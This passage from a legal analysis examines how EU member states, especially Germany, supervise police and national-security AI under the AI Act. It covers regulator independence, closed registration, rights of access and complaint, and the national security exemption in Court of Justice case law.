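The second option is open only to a body that meets all the conditions, and the government's case is weaker on this point. In March 2026 the Bundesrat warned that the chamber might not comply with Articles 41 to 44 and that the EU could open infringement proceedings. The state of Hamburg had also told the government that its draft breached Article 74(8), although Hesse accepted the government's reasoning in full. The Bundesregierung (2026) replied to the Bundesrat that it had examined the point thoroughly and that the chamber met the conditions. According to the bill, the federal president appoints the agency's leaders, and a statute governs their terms and outside activities.

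The Austrian judgment is the main difficulty for the German chamber. Its members are free from instructions only when they sit as the chamber. In their main jobs they run an agency whose AI work the digital ministry oversees and pays for. The chamber uses the agency's staff and equipment and has no budget of its own in law. The Court said in 2012 that a supervisor could be independent without a separate budget, but the 2016 directive requires one. The directive also expects members to have experience in data protection, which the heads of a network regulator may not have. In the chamber's favour, no minister has a right to information about its cases, unlike in Austria, where the chancellor had one, and its staff do not take orders from a ministry while they work for it. If the case reached the Court, Germany could well lose, although its chamber is much closer to the standard than Hungary's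 minister.

Two other provisions could bring the chamber closer to the ministries. Before it acts against a police force, it must inform the authority that oversees the force and give it time to comment. The chamber can skip this step in an emergency with other public bodies, but never with law enforcement. The right to comment doesn't allow the interior ministry to give instructions, but it means the ministry will hear in advance of every planned measure against the federal police. The finance ministry has more power over tax cases. The Federal Network Agency needs the ministry's consent to enforce the Act against federal tax authorities, and if they cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

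The other provision lets a public body ask the Federal Network Agency whether its software counts as high-risk AI, provided that the responsible ministry pays. The agency must publish the main reasons for its answer. The interior ministry could thus pay for advice on a police system that the agency's president may later have to judge as head of the chamber.

#### What the chamber cannot examine

The chamber may not review whether the police met the conditions for a particular use of remote biometric identification, such as a search for one suspect. Courts can already review these uses, and the government wanted to prevent contradictory decisions. The chamber can still check whether a face-matching system works properly.

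It is less clear who enforces the bans on police AI, which already apply. The law gives the chamber authority only over high-risk systems, and these do not include systems that the Act bans. Everything that the law does not assign elsewhere goes to the Federal Network Agency as a whole, which has no comparable guarantee of independence. The government told the Bundesrat that supervisors would handle bans and high-risk systems together within their sectors, which suggests that it expects the chamber to do both.

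### Staff and money

The German bill also estimated how many people the new supervision needs.

| Federal body | New posts | Yearly cost | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 43 | about €12.5 million | Most supervision under the AI Act, advice, and a test environment for companies |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | about €2.5 million | Cybersecurity of AI systems and approval of certifiers |
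| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 | about €1.5 million | Advice on AI that police and other security bodies use |
| Federal data protection commissioner | 4.6 | about €1 million | Cooperation with the Federal Network Agency |

The 43 posts have to cover much more than the police. The bill allows 28,480 hours a year for the agency's market surveillance, or about 18 people working 1,600 hours each. They will also supervise AI in fields such as hiring and education, so the chamber has to share them. The German government wrote that the agency's staff often lack specialist knowledge of particular kinds of AI, so it expects to pay outside experts.

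Police and other security bodies will get eight specialists to help them assess and test their systems, while the data protection commissioner will get fewer than five, mainly to work on joint guidelines and discuss difficult cases. The eight specialists may improve the systems, since police need to understand what they buy. But the police may then know much more about a system than the people who inspect it.

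The figures for the states are harder to interpret. The federal government estimated their costs at about €33 million a year by extrapolating from states that do 76.5% of market surveillance work. Most of the money is for inspectors of products such as technical equipment. The Bundesrat complained that the estimate did not separate out the new supervisors for state authorities, including state police. The federal government saw no concrete sign that the estimate was wrong, and said that the constitution requires the states to pay for the work themselves.

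Independent supervisors do not necessarily have the technical skills they need, and skilled ones are not necessarily independent. Italy's cybersecurity agency may be able to test a risk-scoring program, but the prime minister can dismiss its head, while a data protection authority can refuse a minister's wishes but may have nobody who can run the test. A government can hire engineers in a year or two if it finds the money, but it can free a supervisor from ministerial control only by changing the law.

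### Fines on public bodies

Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets each member state decide how far supervisors can fine its public authorities. A company that uses a banned AI system risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Germany's law rules out any fine on public bodies, including the federal police. The European Data Protection Supervisor, however, can fine EU agencies such as Frontex up to €1.5 million for breaking the same bans.

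The exemption from fines is defensible because a fine on a police force moves public money from one budget to another, and the force may make up the loss by cutting services. An order to stop using a system affects the force more directly, and the German supervisors can issue such orders. But if a force ignores an order, the supervisor generally cannot impose a daily fine to make it comply, because German administrative law also generally rules out coercive penalties against public authorities. The supervisor would have to rely on the ministry above the force, the courts or public criticism.

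## What supervisors and affected people can find out

The power to order an agency to stop using a system is of little use if the supervisor does not know the system exists or cannot see how it works. Suppose that in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a police force buys a newly marketed program that scores how likely suspects are to reoffend. Officers use the scores to choose whom to monitor closely after their release. The company selling the program knows the most about it and the suspects know the least.

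### Before the sale: the company judges its own product

The company first decides whether the high-risk duties apply to its product. Article 6(3) lets a provider declare a system not high-risk, even in a listed field such as policing, if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. A company that sells risk scores could argue that its program only prepares an officer's decision.

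The argument would fail because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. In EU data protection law, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their behaviour, so a reoffending score is a form of profiling.

The limit is harder to apply to related products. A program that only collects a suspect's convictions on one page does not evaluate anything, so its maker may have a good case for the exception. If an update makes the program highlight worrying patterns, it has probably become a profiling tool, but the supervisor may never learn of the update.

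A company that uses the exception must record its reasons before the sale, register the product and show the reasons to the authorities on request. The European Union's 2026 amendment removed the summary of these reasons from the registration. Companies must still state which condition they rely on, but Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that entries for police products omit this. A supervisor can therefore see from the registration that a company considers its police product low-risk, but must ask the company for its reasons. If the supervisor disagrees, it can order the company to meet the high-risk duties, and the company faces a fine if it misclassified the product to avoid them.

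A high-risk product must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. Under Article 43, a company that develops police risk scores does this check itself. It verifies its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the program as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outside body takes part, so the supervisor learns nothing at this stage.

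The rules for biometric systems are stricter. Unless the company has fully applied EU-recognised technical standards or specifications, an outside assessor called a notified body must examine the system. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority does this job. Before the police first use the system, it can read the documentation, run its own tests and, if that is not enough, examine the trained model. The authority will later supervise a product it approved, and may be slow to find fault with its own decision. But its certificate lasts at most four years, and the system must be reassessed before the certificate can be renewed.

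A reoffending score can affect someone's liberty as much as a face match can, so the stakes are a weak reason for checking it less strictly. The shortage of qualified assessors is a better one. The Commission can extend outside assessment to policing tools without a new law, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

### Urgent use before approval

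Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise temporary use of a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In an emergency, the police can start without this authorisation if they request it during or after the use "without undue delay", but the Act sets no fixed deadline. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and discard the results.

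A reoffending score would rarely qualify, because monitoring released suspects is routine work. The rule is more likely to matter in the hours after a terrorist attack, when police want to profile many possible accomplices.

The authority may approve the use only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements, so it must decide under time pressure, before the normal assessment is finished. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, but it does not have to share sensitive operational data. Discarding the results does not undo an arrest that officers have already made because of them. A force that uses a system under such an authorisation may also not have to send the authority its impact assessment, so the supervisor can have less information about a system that has not completed the normal assessment.

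### A register that the public cannot open

A company must enter its program in an EU database before selling it, and the police force must register its use of the program. If a force finds that a product is missing from the database, it may not use it. Anyone can read most entries, but under Article 49(4) those for policing, migration and asylum, and for biometrics in law enforcement and border control, go into a closed section. Only the Commission and the authorities responsible for these fields under Article 74(8) have access to that section. Germany's federal data protection commissioner probably does not, because the law gave supervision of these fields to a chamber inside the Federal Network Agency.

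The closed entries also contain less.

| Information | Most other high-risk systems | Police systems |
|---|---|---|
| Company, product name and purpose | Public | Supervisors only |
| Countries where the product is available | Public | Supervisors only |
| Public body that uses it | Public | Supervisors only |
| Data used and basic logic | Public | Not in the entry |
| Declaration of conformity | Public | Not in the entry |
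| Summaries of impact assessments | Public | Not in the entry |

Even short entries would let a data protection authority that is also the market surveillance authority list the registered systems of every force in the country without waiting for the forces to consult it.

The database works only if companies and police forces use it. An authority can order a company to register and can eventually ban its product if it does not, but the authority must first learn of the product some other way. A tender notice may reveal the purchase, unless the police force bought the product under an exception for security contracts. An employee may also report the product, and EU whistleblower protections cover breaches of the AI Act.

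### What the force must write down

Article 27 requires the force to assess the program's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often officers will use the scores, which groups the program is likely to affect, how it could harm them and who will oversee it. It must also set out what the force will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

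The force sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval. For a similar later use, the force may rely on an earlier assessment or one the company wrote. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also copy or refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment. Reusing documents saves work and does little harm if the first document was thorough, but a data protection assessment may not cover whether the program treats one group worse than another.

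The article does not require the force to publish the assessment or to consult the people who will be scored. The supervisor may therefore be the only outsider who reads the assessment.

### What inspectors can demand

The company must give the authority access to its documentation and data. The documentation states what the program is designed to optimise for, how accurate it is for particular groups and how the company tested it, and includes signed and dated test reports. An inspector could use it to find out whether the company counted every new arrest as reoffending or only new convictions. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a program trained on arrests partly predicts police activity.

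The authority can get source code only as a last resort, and the code may be of limited use, because the scores of a program that has learned from data depend mostly on the learned parameters. The Act expressly lets a notified body examine the trained model of a biometric system, but Article 74(13), which covers market surveillance, mentions only source code. The authority may therefore need to run the program on test cases of its own choosing.

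Tests on the company's data also cannot show whether the scores are accurate for this force's suspects. To check that, inspectors need to know which suspects reoffended and what score each one had received. The force must keep the program's logs for a period that suits the program's purpose, and for at least six months. Forecasts of reoffending usually cover a longer period, so a force that keeps logs for only six months could delete them before anyone can check the forecasts.

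Inspectors can also use the general powers of EU product law, such as visiting premises, and the Act applies these powers to organisations that use AI, including police forces. A force that discovers a serious incident must tell the company and the authority. Breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so a discriminatory score could be one. The force does not have to report sensitive operational data, meaning data about criminal investigations or prosecutions that could jeopardise proceedings if disclosed.

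#### Documents that stay with the police

If the force builds the program itself, Article 78(3) requires it to keep the technical documentation on police premises. The force must give the market surveillance authority immediate access or a copy on request, but only staff with the right security clearance may read the documentation.

This can work well if the authority has cleared engineers. If it has none, it may have to wait for staff to be vetted, and who does the vetting depends on national law. A government could slow an inspection without refusing it, especially if the ministry that runs the police also controls clearances. The wording also limits access to the authority's own staff. The German government expects the Federal Network Agency to hire outside experts for its AI work, and they may be unable to read the documents even with clearance.

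The rule does not apply to a program the police bought, because the company holds the documentation. Inspectors could therefore find a commercial product easier to examine than one the police wrote.

### Equality and human rights bodies

Article 77 concerns public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, human rights institutions and data protection authorities. The original version, the European Union's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024), let them request the documentation of high-risk systems directly and only required them to inform the market surveillance authority.

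Since August 2026, rights bodies have had to ask the market surveillance authority for access to documents about AI systems. The authority must grant access without undue delay, and get the documents from the company or the police if it does not have them. Rights bodies can now request information as well as documentation, and their requests are no longer limited to high-risk systems. If the documents do not show whether someone has breached fundamental rights law, a rights body can still ask the authority to arrange a technical test of a high-risk system.

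The digital rights network EDRi argued in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the amendments as a whole weaken the AI Act. Their effect under Article 77 depends on the country. An equality body with few lawyers may benefit if an authority has to collect the documents for it. But the authority can also delay access, and in Hungary the rights body would be asking a minister for documents about the government's own police.

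Recital 36 of the amendment confirms that bodies with strong powers under other laws, such as data protection authorities, keep those powers, so they lose little. An equality body that has no power over the police under national law depends entirely on the new route.

Even after the change, a rights body still has to know about a system before it can ask about it, and it cannot open the closed section of the database. The market surveillance authority must inform the rights body if someone reports a serious incident involving fundamental rights, or if an investigation finds a risk to them, but the harm may already have happened by then.

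The scope of the Article 77 powers is still open to argument. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission welcomed a draft EU note's clarifications on access to documents and joint investigations, but warned that several sections of the note risked unduly narrowing the powers.

### What the suspect can find out

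Suppose the program has scored a woman as likely to reoffend. Officers visit her home several times a month, and she wants to know why.

For most high-risk systems, the organisation must tell people that it uses AI in decisions about them. For police, the AI Act refers to the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets member states delay or withhold individual information to protect investigations. People affected by police AI may therefore see only a general notice on the force's website.

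She can ask the police for the data they hold about her, including the score, which is personal data. But the directive's right of access, unlike that in the General Data Protection Regulation, does not expressly include the logic behind an automated decision. The police may also refuse her request if disclosure would obstruct an investigation. They may sometimes withhold their reasons, but must record them for the data protection authority.

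#### Access through the data protection authority

If the police refuse, she can ask the data protection authority to check the data for her under Article 17 of the directive. The authority only has to tell her that it has made all necessary checks, not whether it found a mistake or even whether the police hold a score.

The Court of Justice examined this procedure in case C-333/22, decided in November 2023. Belgian authorities had refused a man a security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. He asked the body that supervises police data to get him access to his records, and it replied only that it had made the necessary checks. He and the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights organisation, went to court.

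The Court upheld Article 17 but ruled that an authority makes a binding decision when it closes such a check, and that the person must be able to challenge that decision. The authority should be free to tell the person more than the minimum if that would not harm the public interests at stake. If it cannot say more, a judge must be able to examine its reasons and the evidence behind them.

The woman in the example can therefore have a judge look at records that she may not see herself. She still has to decide whether to sue, and possibly pay a lawyer, without knowing whether there is anything to find.

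#### Complaints and explanations

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a civil liberties group could complain about the program even if no suspect knows their own score. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision. By contrast, someone who complains to the data protection authority under the directive can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or gives no update within three months.

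Article 86 gives people the right to have an organisation explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or rights. The woman could ask what part the score played in the decision to monitor her and what else the police considered.

This right has two weaknesses in policing. EU or national law can make exceptions, so a government could exclude police decisions if the exception complies with EU law. The right also covers only decisions taken by the system's user. If the police show the score to a judge who then orders detention, the police have not taken the decision, and the detained person would have to challenge the score in the criminal proceedings.

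### What already applies

The 2026 amendment postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and the main duties that follow from it. The articles on conformity assessment, urgent use and registration took effect in August 2026, but they have little to apply to until the classification rule starts. Live facial recognition by police is different, because the exceptions to the ban on it already require an impact assessment and registration.

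| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access, complaints and indirect checks under the directive | National law has had to provide for them since May 2018 |
| Confidentiality (Article 78) | Applies since August 2025 |
| Requests by rights bodies (Article 77) and complaints (Article 85) | Apply since August 2026, but there are few documents to request |
| Self-assessment, urgent use and registration (Articles 43, 46 and 49), access to data and code (Article 74), explanations (Article 86) | Formally apply since August 2026, with little practical effect until December 2027 |
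| Classification (Article 6) and impact assessment (Article 27) | Apply from December 2027 |

A person scored by a police program can already complain that the program is banned, for example because it predicts crime from personality traits alone. For almost everything else, they have to rely on the directive.

If the police use a program of a type first sold before December 2027, a suspect may have to wait until August 2030 for the right to an explanation under Article 86, because the grace period for older systems covers the high-risk duties of both the company and the police force. In *AI Omnibus*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which opposed the delay from the start, expects providers of non-compliant systems to rush them to market in the meantime.

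### Which secrets protect police work

Police have good reasons to keep some things secret. A suspect who learns that detectives are watching may flee or destroy evidence. Police files contain information about victims and witnesses, and technical documents can help someone attack a system or evade it. Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors. A useful test is whether disclosing information to a particular person would cause one of these harms or only expose a mistake.

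The exclusion of sensitive operational data is largely justified, because it covers only data whose disclosure could harm criminal proceedings. But the police are the first to judge whether it could, and the details of a wrong score are often in a case file. A data protection authority can check their judgement, since the directive gives it access to the personal data that police process. A market surveillance authority without those powers may have to rely on what the police say.

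The rules on security clearance also serve a legitimate purpose, and they hardly hinder supervision if the authority has enough cleared staff. Trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding anything from an inspector, because the Act binds inspectors to confidentiality. But this duty may prevent the public from learning about a proven fault, even after the company has corrected it.

Authorities have a defensible reason to give everyone the same standard answer under Article 17. If they gave full answers to people whom the police were not investigating and short ones to suspects, a short answer would warn the suspect. But with a standard answer, someone whose record contained an error may never learn that the authority found it. The ruling in C-333/22 allows fuller answers if they are harmless, although the more often authorities give them, the more a short one reveals.

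The closed register is the hardest to justify, at least for a program that scores suspects for reoffending. Knowing that a force uses such a program does not help anyone avoid a score that depends on their past convictions. The rule covers all police systems, whether or not publishing a particular entry would do harm. Keeping information from the public also does not explain why the closed entries leave out the program's logic and the impact assessments, since only the Commission and supervisors can read those entries. The best explanation is that a single database describing police AI across Europe would attract hackers. The EU could meet that concern by publishing each system's name, maker and purpose, and letting forces ask the supervisor to withhold an entry if publishing it would endanger an investigation.

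## The national security exemption and where it ends

The closed register at least gives supervisors a list of police systems. But the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for national security, so a security service does not have to register such a system, assess its effect on people's rights or show its documentation to a market surveillance authority. The size of this gap depends on how governments and courts define national security, and on whether anyone outside the government can check that a system qualifies for the exemption.

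### What Article 2(3) exempts

Article 2(3) preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. It also exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public agencies or private companies. The exemption extends to systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. It would therefore cover a foreign intelligence service that runs such an analysis on its own computers and sends the result to a European partner. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendment left all of this unchanged.

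The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, so a system that also serves another purpose falls under the Act. It applies only "in so far" as a system is used for those purposes, so the same program can be exempt in one office and regulated in another. Recital 24 of the adopted text from the Council of the EU explains how these limits apply.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
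|---|---|
| Police use a system made for national security, even temporarily | Yes, and the police should ensure that it complies |
| A company sells a system for both policing and national security | Yes, and the company must ensure that it complies |
| A security service uses that same system for national security | Not to that use |
| A security service uses a system sold only for policing | Not to that use |

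A police force that borrows an AI system from a security service must verify that the system complies with the AI Act before using it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). This could be difficult, because the maker had no duty to test or document the system to the Act's standard, and the security service may keep the design secret. The force may also become the system's provider under Article 25, although until December 2027 it mainly has to avoid the banned practices.

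Article 2(4) separately exempts authorities outside the EU that use AI while cooperating with European police under an agreement. The exemption applies only if their country adequately protects people's rights, which the market surveillance authority for policing has to assess. European police who act on the results remain responsible for using them lawfully.

### Article 4(2) and the Court of Justice

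Governments have argued that EU law does not apply when they act to protect national security, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in two judgments of 6 October 2020.

In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), a British campaign group challenged a law that let ministers order telecoms companies to hand bulk data about people's communications to the intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), French campaigners challenged rules that made such companies keep the data. The Court accepted that each state defines its own essential security interests and chooses how to protect them, but held that "the mere fact" that a measure protects national security does not free a state from EU law.

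The Court of Justice of the EU held that EU privacy rules for electronic communications cover everything telecoms companies do with personal data, including what a government orders them to do, so both laws had to comply with those rules. But if the state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duty on the companies, the Court held that only national law protects the people concerned, unless the Law Enforcement Directive applies.

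A state may not make companies keep or transmit everyone's data indiscriminately as a routine measure, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020). But it may depart from the normal confidentiality rules if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable.

The Court also defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. The risk of crime, even serious crime, falls under public security instead. The Commission's guidelines exclude road safety and the administration of justice from national security as well.

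A later judgment, C-33/22, made clear that an organisation's main job does not decide whether the exemption applies. An Austrian parliamentary committee was investigating whether politicians had influenced the office responsible for counter-terrorism. It published the name of a witness, an undercover police investigator who had asked for anonymity. The committee's defenders argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply because the inquiry concerned national security. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-33/22* (2024) summarises the finding that scrutinising a security office is not in itself an activity that protects national security. In the full judgment, the Court added that even an authority whose main activity is national security must follow the GDPR in its other work.

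Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court, applied the same reasoning to telecoms in a 2026 opinion on Estonia's refusal to let a telecoms company use Huawei equipment. She said that national security measures must still be proportionate under EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the EU. According to MediaLaws, she relied on the Court's recent *Protectus* judgment, which repeats the formula from 2020.

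### The dispute over the wording

The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military AI. In 2022 the member states adopted a negotiating position that extended the exemption to defence and national security, while the European Parliament kept the narrower version. The states largely prevailed in the final negotiations, although the agreed text kept the condition that the AI be used "exclusively" for the exempt purposes.

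In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traced the wording to 2021, when the member states tried to put a similar exemption, covering both public and private bodies, into a proposed EU regulation on electronic privacy. She wrote that the AI Act's version arguably contradicts the Court's case law because it ignores the distinction between a state acting alone and a state acting through companies.

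This objection is weaker than it looks because the Court drew that distinction when interpreting one particular directive. In the same judgment, it accepted that an older data protection directive, with broader wording, had excluded security-related processing regardless of who carried it out. The AI Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" resembles the older directive. EU legislators can generally decide how far a regulation reaches, so the Court seems more likely to interpret the exemption strictly than to strike it down.

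Police forces lobbied over the Act too, though mainly for exceptions to the rules on law enforcement. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, quotes an internal document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for "important changes" in the member states' position, including the exception from publishing which systems the police use. Statewatch also reports that the French authorities played a key role in weakening safeguards, and it expects litigation over the scope of the national security exemption.

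Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than on who runs it, and any AI that serves law enforcement purposes falls within the Act. The guidelines also place the activities of Europol and Frontex within the Act, so neither agency can claim the exemption as a security body. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

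### Four systems on the boundary

An organisation that sells or uses a system does not have to apply for the exemption or tell a supervisor that it is relying on it. The organisation first decides for itself whether the Act applies, and a supervisor or court can correct that decision only after learning of the system. If the exemption applies, only national oversight bodies can supervise the system, and they differ greatly in how much information they can access.

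#### A face-matching tool that police and a security service share

If a police force and a security service search the same photographs with the same program, its provider must meet the AI Act's requirements because the program is used for law enforcement as well as national security. The market surveillance authority and the data protection authority can examine the police searches, but the service's national security searches remain exempt.

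In practice, whoever enters the reason for a search decides its classification. If a detective asks the service to run a search for a burglary case, the exemption should not apply, because the Act counts work that others do on behalf of the police as law enforcement. But the service may find a match in its own work and pass it to the police as a tip. The directive covers the police once they record the tip, but their supervisor may have no right to see the search that produced it. A defendant could question the match at trial if the prosecution discloses where it came from.

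Under the Commission's guidelines, live facial recognition is exempt if an intelligence agency commissions it to gather intelligence, even if a private operator runs the cameras. Police who used the same cameras to find a suspect would have to fit one of the narrow exceptions to the ban.

#### A counter-terrorism unit inside a police force

Terrorism is both a crime and the Court's example of a threat to national security, so a unit that investigates a planned attack is doing law enforcement and national security work. Under the Commission's reading, the unit must follow the AI Act, because a system whose purpose is to prevent or investigate crime does not serve national security exclusively.

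The unit has a better argument for the exemption if it uses AI to monitor an extremist movement without suspecting anyone of an offence. But the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and the unit would still have to show that the threat was serious enough to destabilise the state.

A police force is the first to decide whether the national security exemption covers its AI system. The market surveillance authority can dispute that decision by demanding information about the system, and the force can contest the demand in court. The exemption is less clear in data protection law. A recital of the Law Enforcement Directive lists the activities of "agencies or units dealing with national security issues" among those outside the directive's scope, which suggests that the whole unit might be exempt. The judgment in C-33/22 suggests otherwise, because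 it bases the exemption on the activity rather than the body carrying it out, but it concerned the GDPR. Until a court settles the question, a data protection authority may have to litigate before it can inspect.

#### Border screening against a security watchlist

Suppose border guards use a program that compares travellers with a list of suspected extremists. The Act applies to the program because it serves border control. The security service that compiled the list may have used AI to choose the names, and that use can be exempt. A supervisor could therefore confirm that the program correctly matches a traveller to the list and still be unable to find out why that person is on it.

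Hungarian immigration cases show how much this can matter, although they are not about AI. In *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026), a lawyer at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation that litigates such cases, describes a system in which the security agencies' opinions bind the immigration authority. Neither the authority nor the person concerned learns why the agencies consider that person a threat. Hungarian courts can read the classified file, but the person cannot answer allegations they have never seen.

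EU law protects such people even when a state invokes security. In *ZZ*, a 2013 case about an EU citizen refused entry to the United Kingdom, the Court held that a state may restrict the right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary, and that the person must be told at least the essence of the reasons. Matevžič presents *Bukla* as the latest ruling to strengthen this right to know. A traveller can therefore challenge the refusal of entry, which may be the only way to test the list from outside. The data protection authority can check what the border guards did, and the EDPS can do so for Frontex officers, but the list itself is the responsibility of whoever oversees the security service.

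#### A vendor with both kinds of customer

A company that offers the same facial recognition product to police and intelligence agencies must make it comply with the AI Act. The product's classification depends on what the company says in its instructions, contracts and advertising, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own statements. A market surveillance authority can compare those statements with the company's customer list, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority.

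Recital 24 lets a security service use a product made for police, so a company can sell both of them the same version, one that complies with the Act. It needs a second version only if the service wants something the Act forbids or wants to hide the product from the supervisor. Vogiatzoglou predicted on Verfassungsblog that vendors serving both would need two products, one compliant and one not, but she doubted that separate products would be profitable. If she is right about profitability, many security services will end up with software that has met the Act's requirements, even though no supervisor can check how they use it.

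According to *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2025), governments increasingly buy spyware and tools for data mining and prediction from private companies, including Palantir, but it remains unclear how far EU law applies to these purchases. The 2020 judgments concerned telecoms companies that handled the data themselves. A vendor that installs software on a security service's own computers and never handles the data has much less in common with those companies.

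### What the Pegasus inquiry found

Pegasus is spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator complete access to a target's phone. It is not an AI system in the sense of these cases, but the scandal over its use shows how governments invoke national security when outsiders ask questions. After researchers found traces of it on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in several member states, the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in 2022, which reported in May 2023.

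In Poland, one target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's campaign for the 2019 election. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, an agency that fights crime, carried out the surveillance. The Polish government declined to meet the committee's delegation when it visited Warsaw. Spain acknowledged that its intelligence service had monitored, with a judge's approval, 18 people linked to the Catalan independence movement. Researchers had counted at least 65 targets, but information about the others remained an official secret.

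In March 2021 the Greek parliament barred the authority for communications privacy from telling people that the state had tapped their phones for national security reasons. A journalist had asked the authority about his own phone a few months earlier. In Hungary, where the justice minister approves surveillance on national security grounds, the data protection authority investigated the use of Pegasus spyware and found no breach of the law. Even a supervisor with the power to inspect will find few breaches if the law lets a minister approve almost any surveillance.

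The committee could not force governments to answer, so it relied heavily on journalists, technical researchers and voluntary witnesses. Its picture of individual cases is therefore incomplete, and governments disputed parts of it. The refusals to answer are better established and matter more for the AI Act. An anti-corruption agency would struggle to claim the exemption under the Act's purpose test, but someone outside the agency has to be able to apply that test. In June 2023 the Parliament called for a common legal definition of national security as a ground for surveillance, but the AI Act, adopted a year later, does not contain one.

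### The case for the exemption

Governments have good reasons to keep their security services out of a product safety law. Documentation that shows what a system can detect also shows what it misses, and both would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Security services often rely on information from foreign partners who would stop sharing it if a market regulator could read it. Most market surveillance authorities have no experience of intelligence work, and some governments have not yet appointed one. The member states have never given the EU general responsibility for national security, and if the EU claimed it in a law, it would invite challenges from their constitutional courts.

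Even where the AI Act does not apply, national statutes still govern what a service may collect, and some countries require a judge or an independent commission to approve surveillance in advance. On Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou also describes EU data protection law as a partial safety net when a service uses data that private companies or police originally collected. The 2020 judgments support this view when a company hands over the data, but they do not clearly extend it to what the service does with the data afterwards, which is when it would use AI.

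The European Convention on Human Rights sets a firmer limit because it has no general exclusion for national security. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life to protect national security only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that the United Kingdom had violated the Convention, partly because no independent body authorised the interception.

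The Convention can also apply to a police unit that claims to do national security work. *Szabó and Vissy* (2016) concerned a Hungarian anti-terrorism police unit that could secretly search homes and intercept communications with the justice minister's approval. The same court found a violation because the law could apply to virtually anyone and did not require approval from an independent body, such as a court. When the Pegasus revelations appeared five years later, a minister was still approving surveillance on national security grounds. The Convention gives people a right to a remedy, but the Strasbourg court depends on governments to change their laws. It also rules on complaints years after the event and does not test software, so it cannot replace a supervisor that checks how often a system is wrong.

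### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. This treaty also has a national security exemption, but on different terms. Under Article 3, countries do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

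The treaty's exception is wider than the AI Act's because it does not require that a system serve national security exclusively. It is narrower in requiring countries to respect their human rights obligations, but this condition adds little, since countries that have ratified human rights treaties are already bound by them.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. No EU member state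 appears on the list in its own right, and the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, which leaves out national security. When the treaty takes effect, it will probably not give any EU country's security service a new supervisor.

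## What the record of intelligence oversight shows

National bodies, some of them decades old, already supervise the security services. They alone supervise AI systems that fall under the national security exemption. Their record is also the best evidence of how national supervision of secret work turns out, because the AI Act's supervisors have barely started work.

### Who oversees the services

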